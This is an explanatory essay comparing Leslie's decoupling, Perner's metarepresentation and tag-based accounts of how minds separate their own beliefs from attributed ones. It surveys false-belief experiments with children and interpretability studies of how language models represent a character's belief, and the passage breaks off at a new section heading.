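# Decoupling, metarepresentation and belief boxes: how minds separate their own beliefs from attributed ones, and whether language models do

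## The problem of keeping one's own beliefs apart from other people's

Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality it is red. Anyone who reads those two sentences can say what colour the cup is and what colour Anna thinks it is. The reader can also pretend the cup is full of tea without expecting the table to get wet when it tips over. Psychologists count keeping beliefs and pretence separate from reality as part of "theory of mind", the everyday ability to explain and predict what people do from what they believe, want or pretend. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave language models sentences like the two about Anna. Capable models answered "blue" when asked what colour Anna believed the cup was and "red" when asked what colour it really was.

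Researchers disagree about how the human mind keeps its own beliefs apart from those it attributes to other people. Alan Leslie proposes that the mind marks a copy of a representation as cut off from its usual effects. Josef Perner argues that understanding belief means understanding it as a representation that can be wrong. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich argue that the mind uses the same content in different functional "boxes". This dispute raises the questions of which of these mechanisms, if any, language models have, and whether having one would show that a model has beliefs of its own. The second question is harder, because a system might separate a character's view from the facts of a story without believing anything itself.

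### What a mix-up would cost

A system's *own beliefs* are what it takes to be true, and *attributed beliefs* are those it represents others as holding. If attributed beliefs overwrote a person's own, hearing that Anna thinks a red cup is blue would make that person believe it is blue. Asked to fetch the red cup, they would walk past it. They would tell the next person that the cup is blue, and might conclude that somebody had lost the red one.

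Errors of this sort are examples of what the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby call the scope problem: information can be useful under some conditions and false or harmful outside them. In *Consider the Source* (2000), they point out that inference makes the problem worse, because each wrong conclusion becomes a premise for others.

Overwriting in the other direction would make a person wrong about what Anna believes. If their own "red" replaced Anna's "blue", they would still be right about the cup, but they would expect her to ask for the red cup and see no reason to correct her.

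Cosmides and Tooby also describe the simplest architecture that would have this problem. They call it naïve realism and suspect it was the ancestral condition of all animal minds. A naïve realist has no labels for true and false. Whatever information is in the system guides behaviour, and new information replaces old. Such a mind cannot store Anna's belief "blue" alongside its own belief "red", so it must either replace "red" with "blue" or fail to record what Anna believes.

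### Embedding and functional role

Philosophers commonly treat a belief as an attitude towards a content. The content is what the belief represents, such as that the cup is blue. Believing is one attitude a person can take to that content, but they can also doubt, hope or pretend that the cup is blue. Finding that someone's mind represents this content therefore doesn't establish that they believe it. They may have a different attitude to it, or they may be attributing the belief to someone else.

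One way to keep Anna's content out of one's own beliefs is to embed it. The reader of the story believes the whole of "Anna believes that the cup is blue". That sentence is true, and the reader can reason from it freely: Anna will answer "blue", and will probably argue with anyone who says "red". The words "the cup is blue" occur inside it, but nothing licenses the reader to lift them out and believe them. (With "Anna *knows* that the cup is blue" the reader could do exactly that, so a mind that embeds has to keep track of the verb as well as the person.)

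The alternative is to leave the content as it is and change its *functional role*, which is its pattern of causes and effects: what produces it, which further thoughts it leads to, and what it makes the person do. Someone who supposes, for the sake of argument, that the cup is full of tea can infer that tipping it would soak the tablecloth, just as they could if they believed the cup was full. The supposition has the same content as the belief but a different role, because the person does not fetch a towel and drops the conclusion when they stop supposing.

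Cosmides and Tooby include both devices in a long list of safeguards they think the human mind contains. The list includes operators for attitudes, tags for where information came from, and a capacity to reason from suppositions while holding the results apart from the rest of what one knows until it is clear whether they are worth keeping. A mind could also combine the two devices. To predict Anna, one might suppose that the cup is blue, reason from there, and then store the conclusion under "Anna believes".

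### The false-belief task

Heinz Wimmer and Perner introduced the standard experiment in 1983. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The experimenter then asks the child watching the story where Maxi will look when he comes back. Wimmer and Perner told each child two such stories. According to their abstract, reprinted on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, none of the 3- to 4-year-olds chose the original place in both stories, compared with 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds.

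A simpler version with two dolls is now the usual one. In *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985), a doll named Sally put a marble in her basket and left. The other doll, Anne, moved the marble to her own box. Sally then returned, and the experimenter asked where she would look for it. Of 27 typically developing children, with an average age of four years and five months, 23 answered correctly on both trials.

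The experimenter also asked where the marble really was and where it had been in the beginning. The question about Sally detects one kind of overwriting, in which the child's own knowledge replaces Sally's belief. The question about reality would detect the other kind, in which the child adopts Sally's belief and thinks the marble is in the basket. All 61 children in the study, including 20 autistic children and 14 with Down's syndrome, got the reality question right, so when children failed to keep the two beliefs apart, it was their own knowledge that had replaced Sally's belief.

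The age trend is well established. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies. Children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time at 30 months, were right about half the time at 44 months, and did reliably better than chance from roughly four years. A confused child who guessed between two places would be right half the time, but children under about three and a half do significantly worse because they keep choosing the place where the object really is.

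Counihan (2002), in *What do four-year-olds have in common with Frege?*, gives an odd example of this from a pilot study with eleven Dutch preschoolers. An experimenter and a child hid in a play tent while the teacher was out of the room. When asked whether the teacher had seen them hide, nearly every child said no, confidently and sometimes with delight. When asked where the teacher thought they were, the children answered "here" or "in the tent".

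Young children also make this error about their own past beliefs. In one task, a child sees a crayon box, discovers that it holds sweets, and then has to say what they thought was inside before opening it. Wellman and colleagues found that young children get this wrong as often as they get another person's belief wrong. Present knowledge seems to displace any belief that conflicts with it, including one the child held a minute earlier.

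So an error towards reality shows that the child's own knowledge is supplying the answer, but not why. Wellman and colleagues interpret the trend as a real change in concepts. They argue that the youngest children do not yet understand that a belief can misrepresent the world, since even on simplified tasks, where children did better, scores still rose with age from below chance to above it. Leslie (2000), in *“Theory of Mind” as a Mechanism of Selective Attention*, argues instead that even three-year-olds can attribute beliefs, but that the mechanism they use fills in current reality by default, and they cannot yet suppress that default well enough to select anything else.

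Evidence from one adult suggests that suppressing one's own view is a separate ability from inferring someone else's. In *Seeing it my way*, Samson, Apperly and colleagues (2005) tested WBA, a man with damage to the right frontal and temporal lobes after a stroke. In one set of videos, WBA had to work out that a woman held a false belief about which box contained an object, without knowing where the object was himself. He got 11 of 12 right. In a matched set, he had watched the object move and so knew where it was, and he had striking difficulty. He could still infer another person's view after the stroke, but he struggled to hold back his own. This fits Leslie's explanation of why the task is hard, but WBA had understood belief for fifty years before his stroke, so his results are weak evidence about what three-year-olds understand.

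Passing the task is not conclusive either. Medical Xpress (2021) reports experiments in which the psychologist William Fabricius added a third box that never held the chocolate. Four- and five-year-olds then split evenly between the two empty boxes, as if they had reasoned only that Maxi would get it wrong. That reasoning always gives the right answer when there are only two boxes. The result does not fit easily with the 1985 study, whose second trial also offered three places. Children who guessed between the two empty places would have failed that trial about half the time, but 23 of 27 passed. A difference in procedure may explain the discrepancy.

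The same suspicion applies to language models. Steele and colleagues put two colours into their false-belief stories because a model could pass a one-colour story by repeating the only colour in it. One small model apparently did this when asked what one character thinks another believes. It scored 94% when the text mentioned one colour but 28% when it mentioned two, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Its errors tended towards the real colour, as three-year-olds' errors do.

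### Inside a transformer

An experimenter can inspect and alter every intermediate step in a model's processing, which isn't possible with children. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that predict the next token of a text from the tokens before it. A *token* is a word, a punctuation mark or a fragment of a word. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common scheme that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. The three small models studied in *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) have between 22 and 36 layers.

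Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result back to that vector, so each token position has a running total that every layer reads and adds to. Researchers call this total the *residual stream*, and they call the numbers in the network during a particular run its *activations*. Each layer has several *attention heads*, which move information from one position to another. A head gives each earlier position a weight and copies information forward from the heavily weighted ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

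A language model might be given the prompt "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red. Anna thinks the cup is". It must predict the next word from the vector at the last "is", which starts out with no information about colours. Attention heads must bring in "blue" from earlier in the prompt, either alone or in a form that outweighs "red". Somewhere in this process, the model separates Anna's belief from the cup's actual colour.

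### Why decoding is not enough

The easiest way to look for the separation is to train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, on the model's activations. The experimenter records the residual stream at one layer and one token for many inputs, and labels each recording with the property of interest, such as the colour Anna believes an object to be. Training then finds a weight for each dimension so that the weighted sum predicts the label on new inputs. If accuracy falls to chance when the labels are shuffled, the probe was picking up a real relationship between the activations and the labels.

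A *truth probe* is a linear probe whose labels are "true" and "false". Keller and Eisenmann describe one by Bürger and colleagues that sorted true from false statements with 94% accuracy, using layer 12 of a small model, Llama-3-8B. (Whether "true" here means true in the world or merely true according to the text is a further problem.)

A successful probe shows that information is present at some point in the network, but not that anything later in the network depends on it. A vector with thousands of dimensions can retain traces of much that went into it, and a classifier trained on labelled examples will pick up a trace whether or not the next layer responds to it. Steele and colleagues trained a probe on the activations at the colour word to tell whether the word came from the clause about Anna's belief or the clause about reality. In one seven-billion-parameter model, the probe was right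 every time, at every layer from 1 to 28. Yet the part of those activations that controls the colour of the model's answer did not carry this distinction. Altering it changed answers about reality almost as strongly as answers about Anna.

### Interchange interventions

Results of that kind come from an *interchange intervention*, or activation patching, in which the experimenter runs the network on a base input but forces some of its activations to take the values they would have had on a different, source input. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, treat this as the basic test of whether a network carries out a given algorithm. In the cup example, Anna believes that the cup is blue in the base text and red in the source text. Steele and colleagues copied one small slice of the activations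 from the red run into the blue run at the moment of answering, and changed nothing else. The answer changed from "blue" to "red", so the slice holds a value that affects the output.

The right slice is hard to find because networks rarely keep one variable in one neuron. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network of two hidden neurons that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are true. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of the two, and copying one neuron's value from another run does not have the effect of changing one input. Rotating the coordinates back by 20 degrees makes each coordinate match one input exactly, so copying one coordinate's value does have that effect.

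*Distributed alignment search* learns such a rotation by trial and correction while the network's own weights stay fixed. Write h_base and h_source for the activation vectors of the two runs, and R for a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length one. The patched vector is

h_new = h_base + R Rᵀ (h_source − h_base).

The product R Rᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along those k directions, so the rest of the base run is unchanged. Training adjusts R until the swap makes the model give the source's answer as often as possible. The number of directions can be very small. Steele and colleagues used eight, out of several thousand, for the colour in Anna's belief.

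The training is also the method's weak point. A search that rewards flipped answers may find directions that flip them but that the model doesn't ordinarily rely on, and if the experimenter replaces the rotation with arbitrarily flexible maps, any network can appear to match any algorithm. Steele and colleagues therefore compare each learned subspace with random ones and check whether a subspace trained on one kind of question also controls answers to another kind. They also delete some of the subspaces from ordinary runs to see whether the model still answers correctly. The deletion test deserves the most weight because it involves no transplant from a second run.

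With these tools, experimenters can look for the difference between embedding and functional role. If a transformer embeds attributed beliefs, a mark tying "blue" to Anna should accompany the colour wherever the model stores it, and swapping only that mark should make the model treat blue as the actual colour. If it separates beliefs by role, the stored "blue" could be the same whoever holds the belief, and the difference would lie in how later layers use it.

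## Leslie's decoupling: marking content as cut off from its usual effects

In *Pretense and Representation*, Leslie (1987) approached the problem through pretence. Most children begin to pretend between 18 and 24 months, about two years before they can say where Sally will look for her marble. At that age they are still learning what bananas and telephones are, so it is odd that they can treat a banana as a telephone without becoming confused about either.

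### How pretending could damage a concept

In Leslie's terms, a *primary representation* describes the world literally and guides thought and action directly. Suppose a child had only primary representations. Her concept CUP is useful because it is linked to the sight of cups. To pretend that a shell is a cup, she would have to link CUP to the sight of the shell too. If the new link had the same status as the old ones, CUP would now mean "cup or shell", and every game would broaden it further. She would also get worse at pretending, since she can't pretend that a shell is a cup if shells already count as cups for her. Leslie calls this damage *representational abuse*.

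Pretending with the shell disturbs reference, the link between a concept and the things it stands for. Other kinds of pretence would cause different problems. If a child pretends that an empty cup contains water and stores this as a plain fact, she can no longer infer from "the cup is empty" that there is nothing in it. If she pretends that there is a spoon on a bare table, the concept SPOON has nothing to refer to.

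Leslie counts only three forms of pretence: treating one object as another, giving an object a property it lacks, and inventing an object. A child who pushes a toy car along and makes engine noises may only be doing what people do with toy cars. A child who mistakes a block of wood for soap isn't pretending, because someone who pretends knows at the time how things really are.

A child could also form false beliefs by watching other people pretend. Infants learn what telephones are partly by seeing people talk into them, so a child who saw her mother talk into a banana and took it literally would learn something false about bananas or about her mother. She therefore has to quarantine information from other people's pretence, as well as her own, from her beliefs.

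### The match with reports of belief

Sentences about beliefs behave oddly in the same three ways, and Leslie set the two side by side.

| Pretence | What it disturbs | The same oddity in a report of belief |
|---|---|---|
| A shell is a cup | Reference | In 1987 Mrs Thatcher was the prime minister, but someone could believe that the prime minister lived at 10 Downing Street without believing that Mrs Thatcher did |
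| A doll's clean face is dirty | Truth | "John believes the cat is white" can be true whatever colour the cat is |
| There is a spoon on the bare table | Existence | Someone can believe that the king of France is bald although France has no king |

Philosophers call such contexts *opaque*, because one can't look through the words to the things they stand for. Leslie proposes that pretence and belief reports share these features because the same kind of mental representation underlies both. Leslie (1994) adds in *Pretending and believing* that this would explain why the three forms of pretence appear together in development.

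The match is suggestive, but it doesn't settle much. Reference, truth and existence are the basic ways a representation relates to the world, so any mechanism that let a child entertain false content harmlessly could produce all three kinds of play. Her mind must isolate the pretend content somehow, but we need separate evidence to tell whether it does so by representing an attitude.

### Copying, quoting and anchoring

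Leslie's solution is *decoupling*. The child sees the banana and forms the primary representation *this is a banana*. Her mind copies it and puts the copy in something like quotation marks. The original still guides what she believes and does, so she knows that the thing is a banana and can still treat it as food. The copy loses these usual effects, much as a person can report that John said "The king of France is bald" without implying that France has a king.

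Inside the quotation marks, the mind can change the copy freely. It can take the concept of a telephone from memory and turn "this is a banana" into "this banana is a telephone". That would be nonsense as a plain belief, but it does no harm in quotation marks because the rest of the mind doesn't treat it as true.

The quoted words no longer refer to anything, yet the child is pretending about this banana, not bananas in general. Her mind must therefore tie part of the quotation to its representation of the real object, which Leslie calls *anchoring*. He tentatively suggests that it looks for the closest match between the quotation and what she currently sees. This is easy if she started from the banana in front of her. If she started from a memory of a birthday party, she may have to search the room for something to use as a cake.

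Finally, the mind records whose pretence it is. The result has the form

Agent – Informational Relation – "expression"

where an *informational relation* is an attitude such as pretending or believing. When the mother talks into the banana, the child forms *Mother PRETEND "that banana is a telephone"*. With the anchor included, Leslie writes the relation as

PRETEND (a, "eᵢ", eⱼ)

Here *a* is the agent, "eᵢ" is the quoted expression and eⱼ is the primary representation of the real object, the banana. Leslie calls the whole structure a *metarepresentation*, a word that Perner uses more strictly.

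The child only has to add the quotation marks and terms such as PRETEND to the code she already thinks in. TELEPHONE means the same in play as anywhere else, so she can apply whatever she knows about telephones to the game.

Leslie acknowledges that the idea of quotation has run into problems before. The logician Rudolf Carnap used it in 1947 to analyse reports of mental states, and Alonzo Church showed three years later that the analysis failed. Leslie adopts the philosopher Jerry Fodor's defence that Carnap's difficulties arose because he was quoting sentences of natural languages, which differ from one another. On this view, quotations in the mind's own code would avoid those difficulties.

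### The empty cup that contains tea

In Leslie's main example, a child sees an empty cup and pretends that it contains tea. The quoted expression is roughly "this empty cup, it contains tea", which looks like a contradiction. Leslie answers that "empty cup" only picks out the object for anchoring, and "it contains tea" gives the content of the pretence. That seems right, since the child isn't pretending that the cup is both empty and full.

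In his 1994 article Leslie used variations on this example to show what the marks contribute:

- *The empty cup is full* is a contradiction.
- *I pretend the empty cup "it is full"* is not.
- *I pretend the cup "it is both empty and full"* is a contradiction again.

The word "pretend" also appears in the last sentence, so it cannot be what removes the contradiction. "Empty" and "full" contradict each other only when they are on the same side of the quotation marks, because the mind checks for contradictions inside the marks and outside them, but not between the two.

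Leslie's rule for inference is that conclusions drawn from quoted premises are also quoted. The child knows that liquid pours out of an overturned container and wets whatever it lands on. When she upends the cup in the game, she uses this knowledge to infer "tea pours out" and then "this table is wet", but the rule keeps the wet table within the game. Without it, she would either come to believe that the table was wet or need a second set of physical laws for play. The command that moves her hand is not quoted, so she really does tip the cup.

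Once a cup has lost its pretend tea, the child must pretend that an empty cup is empty. Leslie tested this at a toy birthday party with ten children aged 26 to 36 months. Each child helped to "fill" two cups from a bottle. The experimenter turned one cup over, shook it, put it back and asked which cup was full and which was empty. All ten children chose correctly, although both cups had been empty throughout. Later a toy seal "emptied" a cup over a toy pig. One child wiped the pig with a tissue, and another pretended to refill the cup.

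The result shows that these children could reason about causes inside a game someone else was leading. It is weaker evidence for quotation marks, because a separate mental workspace for pretence would support the same inferences. The children were also nearly three on average, well past the age at which pretence begins.

### Why the marks are separate from PRETEND

The English verb "pretend" names an attitude and also suspends the usual effects of the clause after it. In Leslie's code, PRETEND only names the attitude, and quotation marks around the content suspend its effects. He separates the two because some attitudes, such as seeing and knowing, suspend nothing. The mind can then use the same pattern of agent and attitude in every case, with quotation marks for PRETEND and BELIEVE and none for SEE and KNOW. A child learning to talk could use this difference to help work out what the corresponding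 verbs mean.

The separation also implies that someone whose marking was impaired should have trouble understanding pretence and false belief but not what other people can see. Leslie thought autism might be such a case. Autistic children engage in little pretend play. In the 1985 experiment with Sally's marble, 80% of the autistic children failed, while 86% of the children with Down's syndrome passed despite a lower average IQ. But in research by Peter Hobson, autistic children did as well as expected for their mental age on tasks that asked what another person could see.

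This pattern fits the theory, but a child can work out a line of sight from the positions of eyes and objects without representing an attitude. Hobson's tasks may also have been easier. A fifth of the autistic children passed the Sally task, so the impairment cannot be total in all of them unless those who passed found another way to the answer.

### Pretending and understanding pretence as one ability

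A child playing alone represents *I PRETEND "this empty cup, it contains tea"*. When her mother is the one pretending, the child represents *Mother PRETEND "this empty cup, it contains tea"*. Leslie therefore expects children to start pretending and understanding other people's pretence at about the same age, and he thinks they do. Even 18-month-olds can share pretend games with older siblings.

Belief develops differently from pretense. *Pretense and Representation Revisited* (Leslie, 2002) argues that having a belief is a matter of how the mind processes a representation and requires no concept of belief, so a one-year-old or a monkey can have beliefs without being able to attribute any. Pretending is something a person decides to do. People have to represent the goal of pretending to pretend deliberately, just as they have to represent the goal of tying their laces to tie them deliberately.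 So a child needs the concept PRETEND for her own pretend games, and once she has it she can apply it to her mother.

Leslie identifies a person's own beliefs by their functional role, and attributed and pretended ones by their embedding. A person's belief that the cup is red, for example, has no label marking it as something they believe.

The argument from goals is open to doubt, because a child at a toy tea party might have the goal of pouring tea for her teddy without thinking of this as pretending. The remaining argument is from timing. Leslie allows that two separate abilities could happen to develop at the same age, but prefers a single mechanism because it is simpler. Perner denies that early pretence requires a concept of representation. Leslie objects that rivals who credit the child with anything less than a concept of an attitude make her a behaviourist.

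### Choosing which belief to attribute

Two-year-olds may already have the format for attributing a belief, yet they can't use it to work out what Sally believes. Leslie argued in 1987 that this is because beliefs are harder to infer than pretence. People who pretend make the content obvious and may even announce it ("This is a telephone!"), but nobody announces that they have a false belief. The child has to infer what Sally saw from what happened, then what she believes, and then what she will do.

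By 1994 Leslie had divided the work between a *theory-of-mind mechanism*, which builds the structures of agent, attitude and content, and a *selection process*, which selects the content to attribute. *Core mechanisms in 'theory of mind'*, by Leslie, Friedman and German, gives a fuller version. The theory-of-mind mechanism produces several candidate contents, always including the child's own belief. That belief is the default, which is sensible because people are usually right about everyday matters. To attribute a false belief, the child must suppress the default until another candidate becomes more salient, which three-year-olds can't yet do reliably.

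Some of the evidence for two mechanisms comes from a task in which a Polaroid camera takes Sally's place. The camera photographs an object, someone moves the object, and the child has to say where it is in the photograph. Three-year-olds tend to fail both this task and the one about Sally, while autistic children tend to fail only the one about Sally. Leslie infers that three-year-olds have an intact theory-of-mind mechanism and weak selection, and that autistic children have the reverse. Selection seems to matter late in life too. German and Hehman (2006), in *Representational and executive selection resources in ‘theory of mind’*, found that making belief tasks more demanding hurt older adults' performance more than younger adults'.

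Studies of infants both support the theory and raise problems for it. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon showed 15-month-olds a person who had not seen an object being moved. The infants looked longer, as if surprised, when she searched where the object really was. Westra (2016) writes in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task* that such findings appear to vindicate those who, like Leslie, hold that three-year-olds have the concept of belief but fail false-belief tasks for lack of attention and control.

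But infants have even less control than three-year-olds. If their own belief were already the default, they should have expected her to search in the right place. Leslie and colleagues suggest that children may learn the default between 15 and 30 months, perhaps because they keep meeting adults who know about things they never saw. That would reconcile the theory with the infant results, but the default would then be learned rather than part of the original design.

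### A test with three boxes

The selection process account predicts that children will have trouble when someone with a false belief wants to avoid something. Suppose Sally has a piece of fish and doesn't want to put it in the box with a sick kitten. While she is away, the kitten moves to the other box. She will avoid the box where she thinks the kitten is and put the fish in the one where the kitten really is. Only about 35% of four- and five-year-olds who pass the standard false-belief task predict this correctly. The wish to avoid something is not difficult to reason about in itself, since even three-year-olds can do so when the person's belief is true (Friedman and Leslie, 2004).

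On Leslie's theory, the task is hard because the child has to suppress both her own belief about the kitten and the box that Sally wants to avoid. This might happen in two ways. In a *cancelling* model, both suppressions apply at once and neutralise each other, so the child's attention stays on the kitten's real location. In a *step-by-step* model, her attention moves from the real location to where Sally thinks the kitten is, and then away from there too.

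With two boxes, both models predict the same answer, so Friedman and Leslie added a third in *Mechanisms of Belief-Desire Reasoning*. Sally wanted to put a clean hat under a box that had no dirty frog under it. She saw a frog under the middle box and left, and the frog then moved under one of the outer boxes. The experimenter asked children which box she would go to. Either outer box is correct, because Sally still thinks the frog is under the middle one and would avoid only that box. The cancelling model predicts that children will choose the outer box with the frog, while the step-by-step model predicts that they will choose the empty one, which they have never had to suppress.

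Sixteen children with an average age of six and a half took part. All had first said correctly where Sally thought the frog was. Two then wrongly predicted that she would go to the middle box. Thirteen chose the box with the frog, and one named both correct boxes.

Another 14 children heard a control story in which Sally knew where one frog was but had not seen a second frog go under another box. Seven children said Sally would go to the empty box, six said the second frog's box and one said both. The bias in the main story therefore did not come from a general preference for boxes with frogs or for stories in which hats get dirty.

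The cancelling model predicted the children's striking preference, 13 to one, between equally good answers. But both models assume suppression, so the experiment compares two versions of Leslie's idea and does not test that idea against a different one. Children might, for example, expect people with false beliefs to go to the wrong place, which here is the frog's box. The control story does not rule this out, because Sally was uninformed in it, not mistaken. Fabricius suspected that younger children use a similar shortcut in the standard task. The children in this experiment could say what Sally believed, but they may not have used that belief to predict where she would go.

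Another result favours the cancelling model. In the two-box task, only 25% of children aged about four and three-quarters answered correctly when asked where Sally would try to put the fish, but 71% did when asked about the *first* place she would try. Leslie and colleagues think that "first" draws attention to where Sally believes the kitten is. The word could help only if children work out her belief again when they predict her action, as they must in the cancelling model. Adults, however, prefer the empty third box, and Leslie and colleagues do not know what causes the change.

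These experiments concern which belief a child attributes. She would face that choice however her mind represented the belief, so none of them bears directly on quotation marks.

### Tagging information instead of quoting it

Cosmides and Tooby think Leslie found one instance of something much more general. In their account, a mind treats a piece of information as true when it lets that information combine freely with everything else it holds. They call this *architectural truth*. Information needs a mark only when its use is limited, and the mark specifies the limits. They call the whole system of marks and rules *scope syntax*.

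Many of the marks have nothing to do with minds. A hunter-gatherer in southern Africa might store "in autumn, the mongongo nuts are edible" or "at Nyae Nyae, there are beetles for arrow poison". Other marks are *source tags*, which record where information came from, such as a particular person, one's own eyes or an earlier inference. Leslie's "Agent" is then a source tag for someone's mind. Cosmides and Tooby would add a tag for time, because Anna may no longer believe what she believed yesterday.

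Cosmides and Tooby cite an experiment by Richard Gerrig and Deborah Prentice, whose participants read a story containing claims such as "Most forms of mental illness are contagious". The participants then judged whether statements were true in the real world. They were faster with statements that conflicted with what they knew than with statements that agreed with it, and faster still when the setting suggested that the questions would come from the story. Cosmides and Tooby take this as a sign that the mind stores such claims separately, with a tag for their source. The evidence is weak, since a bizarre claim may simply be easier to remember.

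Tagging and quoting overlap, because a tag can also limit how content is used. "Clifford claims that" keeps Clifford's claims out of general use much as quotation marks would. But in Leslie's theory a quotation is a copy that doesn't affect what the person thinks about the world, while the original keeps its usual effects. Tagged information may be all the person has on the subject, and they may rely on it. Someone who has stored "at Nyae Nyae, there are beetles for arrow poison" believes it and will go there when they need poison. The tag "at Nyae Nyae" only stops them from looking for the beetles elsewhere.

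People can also add and remove tags. A hunter who never leaves the beetles' range can drop "at Nyae Nyae" without losing anything. A person who begins to doubt a plain fact can tag it with "it appears that", and so examine it without relying on it. Decoupling does neither, since it leaves the original belief unchanged.

Source tags are useful when a source turns out to be unreliable, because the mind can then downgrade everything that came from it. But keeping them takes resources, and Cosmides and Tooby expect the mind to discard them once it has enough support for a claim. Few people, for example, remember who told them that apples are edible. If a claim proves false after its tag is gone, people can no longer trace it or the conclusions they drew from it. So in a mind that uses tags, another person's opinion can become one's own belief in normal operation. Under Leslie's rules, quoted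 content always stays in quotation marks, so the same change would be a malfunction.

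## Perner's metarepresentation: understanding a belief as something that can be wrong

Quotation marks and source tags would both keep Anna's belief that the cup is blue separate from a person's own belief that it is red. Perner argues that a child can keep the two apart long before she understands what a belief is. To understand that Anna believes the cup is blue, the child has to see that Anna is trying to represent the real cup's color correctly and has got it wrong.

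### Three levels of representation

Perner set out this theory in a 1991 book. In his account, an infant begins with a single model of the world, which perception keeps up to date. Suddendorf gives the example, in *The rise of the metamind*, of a cat whose prey disappears behind a bush. The cat keeps hunting because its model still contains the prey, and the model changes when the prey comes out on the other side. A mind of this kind has only the current version of its model, much like Cosmides and Tooby's naïve realist.

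Early in their second year, children start to build other models from parts of the first one. These *secondary representations* can describe the past, the future or something imaginary, and a child can hold several at once. A child following a story on television has one model of the story and another of the room she is sitting in.

At about four she can also model the relation between a representation and what it represents. Perner reserves the word *metarepresentation* for this ability. She can now follow the story while noticing that it is only a television programme, with bad acting.

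Metarepresentation in this sense means representing a representation *as* a representation. In *Pretend Play*, Jarrold, Carruthers and colleagues illustrate what this requires with Oedipus, who thinks of Jocasta as his wife and not as his mother. To metarepresent his belief, one has to represent both whom it is about and how he thinks of her. Copying the belief would not be enough. An artist who paints a portrait from a photograph makes a picture of the sitter, not of the photograph. Similarly, Leslie's quoted copy "this banana is a telephone" is still about the banana. Jarrold and colleagues accept that Leslie's full structure of agent, attitude and content is a metarepresentation, but they doubt that a child needs it to pretend.

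### Tea in the cup, and Anna's blue cup

A child who pretends that the empty red cup is full of tea needs two models, one with an empty cup and one with a full cup. She must keep them separate and use the model with the empty cup when she is really thirsty. But the model with the full cup isn't a mistake, because she doesn't take it to be how things are.

Anna actually believes the cup is blue. A child with several models but no metarepresentation could build a model with a blue cup in it and connect it with Anna, as she might connect a tea party with her mother, but that would not tell her what Anna will do. Anna wants the real cup, which is red in the child's model of the real world, so the child expects her to ask for the red one. To get this right, the child has to understand that Anna takes "the cup is blue" to be true of that very cup and will act on it. This would explain why three-year-olds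 who make mistakes tend to predict that Anna will act according to how things really are, since they know she acts in the real world but don't understand that her actions depend on what she believes about it.

Jarrold and colleagues find one fault in Perner's three levels. Even a baby has desires, and a desire represents something that is not yet the case. A thirsty baby looking at an empty cup has two conflicting contents in mind well before her second year. They suggest that the second year brings the ability to build models of what is not the case at will. Perner's account of pretence survives this correction. But the baby keeps "empty" and "full" apart by believing the cup is empty and wanting it to be full, so a mind can separate contents without imagination.

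### Whether pretending requires a concept of pretending

Perner and Leslie agree that the child must quarantine pretend content. Leslie adds that the child does so by representing someone, herself or her mother, as pretending. An obvious argument for Leslie's view is that children know when they are pretending, since they don't eat their mud pies. Jarrold and colleagues reply that the child only has to treat what she supposes differently from what she believes. She can do that without thinking about her own supposing, just as she can dislike the taste of mud without thinking about her dislike.

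Leslie's other argument was that children start to pretend and to understand other people's pretence at about the same age. This is weaker evidence if a child can understand her mother's telephone call by joining in. She might notice her mother's tone of voice and treat the banana as a telephone herself, without considering her mother's attitude.

Discussing the game itself, by assigning roles or negotiating the plot, would be better evidence of metarepresentation. Carollee Howes and Catherine Matheson followed 72 children and first saw such discussion during play at 30 to 35 months. It took until 42 to 47 months for half the children to do this, about the age at which many pass false-belief tasks. Jarrold and colleagues conclude that pretence shows no convincing sign of metarepresentation before age three or four. But two-year-olds may understand more about a game than they can discuss.

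*Pretend Play as Twin Earth* (Lillard, 2001) reviews an experiment by Hickling, Wellman and Gottfried that depends less on children's speech. A puppet pretended that a glass contained chocolate milk and then left. The child and the experimenter then pretended that the glass was empty. When the puppet came back, 78% of three-year-olds said it thought there was chocolate milk in the glass. They did equally well when they had changed the pretend drink to something like orange juice, so they were not just naming whatever was unreal. Three-year-olds evidently know that what is pretend for one person may not be pretend for another. But this task is easier than the usual one about Sally, because the children had no real drink to ignore.

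### The age gap and "prelief"

If a two-year-old can already represent *Mother PRETEND "that banana is a telephone"*, she also has the format needed to represent Sally's belief about the marble, yet she will fail the false-belief task for another two years.

Leslie attributes the gap to limits on performance. *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the ‘Real Deal’?* (2016) describes the main limit, which is the difficulty of inhibiting one's own belief. Jarrold and colleagues objected that the gap needs no explanation if early pretence is not metarepresentation. They also objected that there was no direct evidence of a selection process in young children. Leslie's later kitten and frog experiments supply some of this evidence, but only for children aged four and over.

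Perner's explanation is that the two-year-old lacks both the concept of belief and a proper concept of pretence. Perner, Baker and Hutton proposed in 1994 that she has a single early concept, *prelief*, that covers both. She understands that someone is acting as if something were so, but does not yet distinguish a person who takes it to be true from one who is pretending.

To test this, they showed children a character who put a carrot into an empty rabbit cage. In one version she had seen a rabbit in the cage, and in the other she knew there was no rabbit. The experimenter asked whether the character believed there was a rabbit in the cage or was only playing. For both versions, three-year-olds said she was only playing, while four-year-olds distinguished belief from pretence.

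Lillard thinks the three-year-olds may call any action that doesn't fit the facts "pretending". That is close to what Perner proposed, though if anything it implies that they understand less. It is a bigger problem for his claim that four-year-olds understand pretence and false belief together. Four-year-olds may have learned about false belief and stopped calling those cases pretending, while still thinking of pretending as a kind of behaviour.

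### Moe the troll

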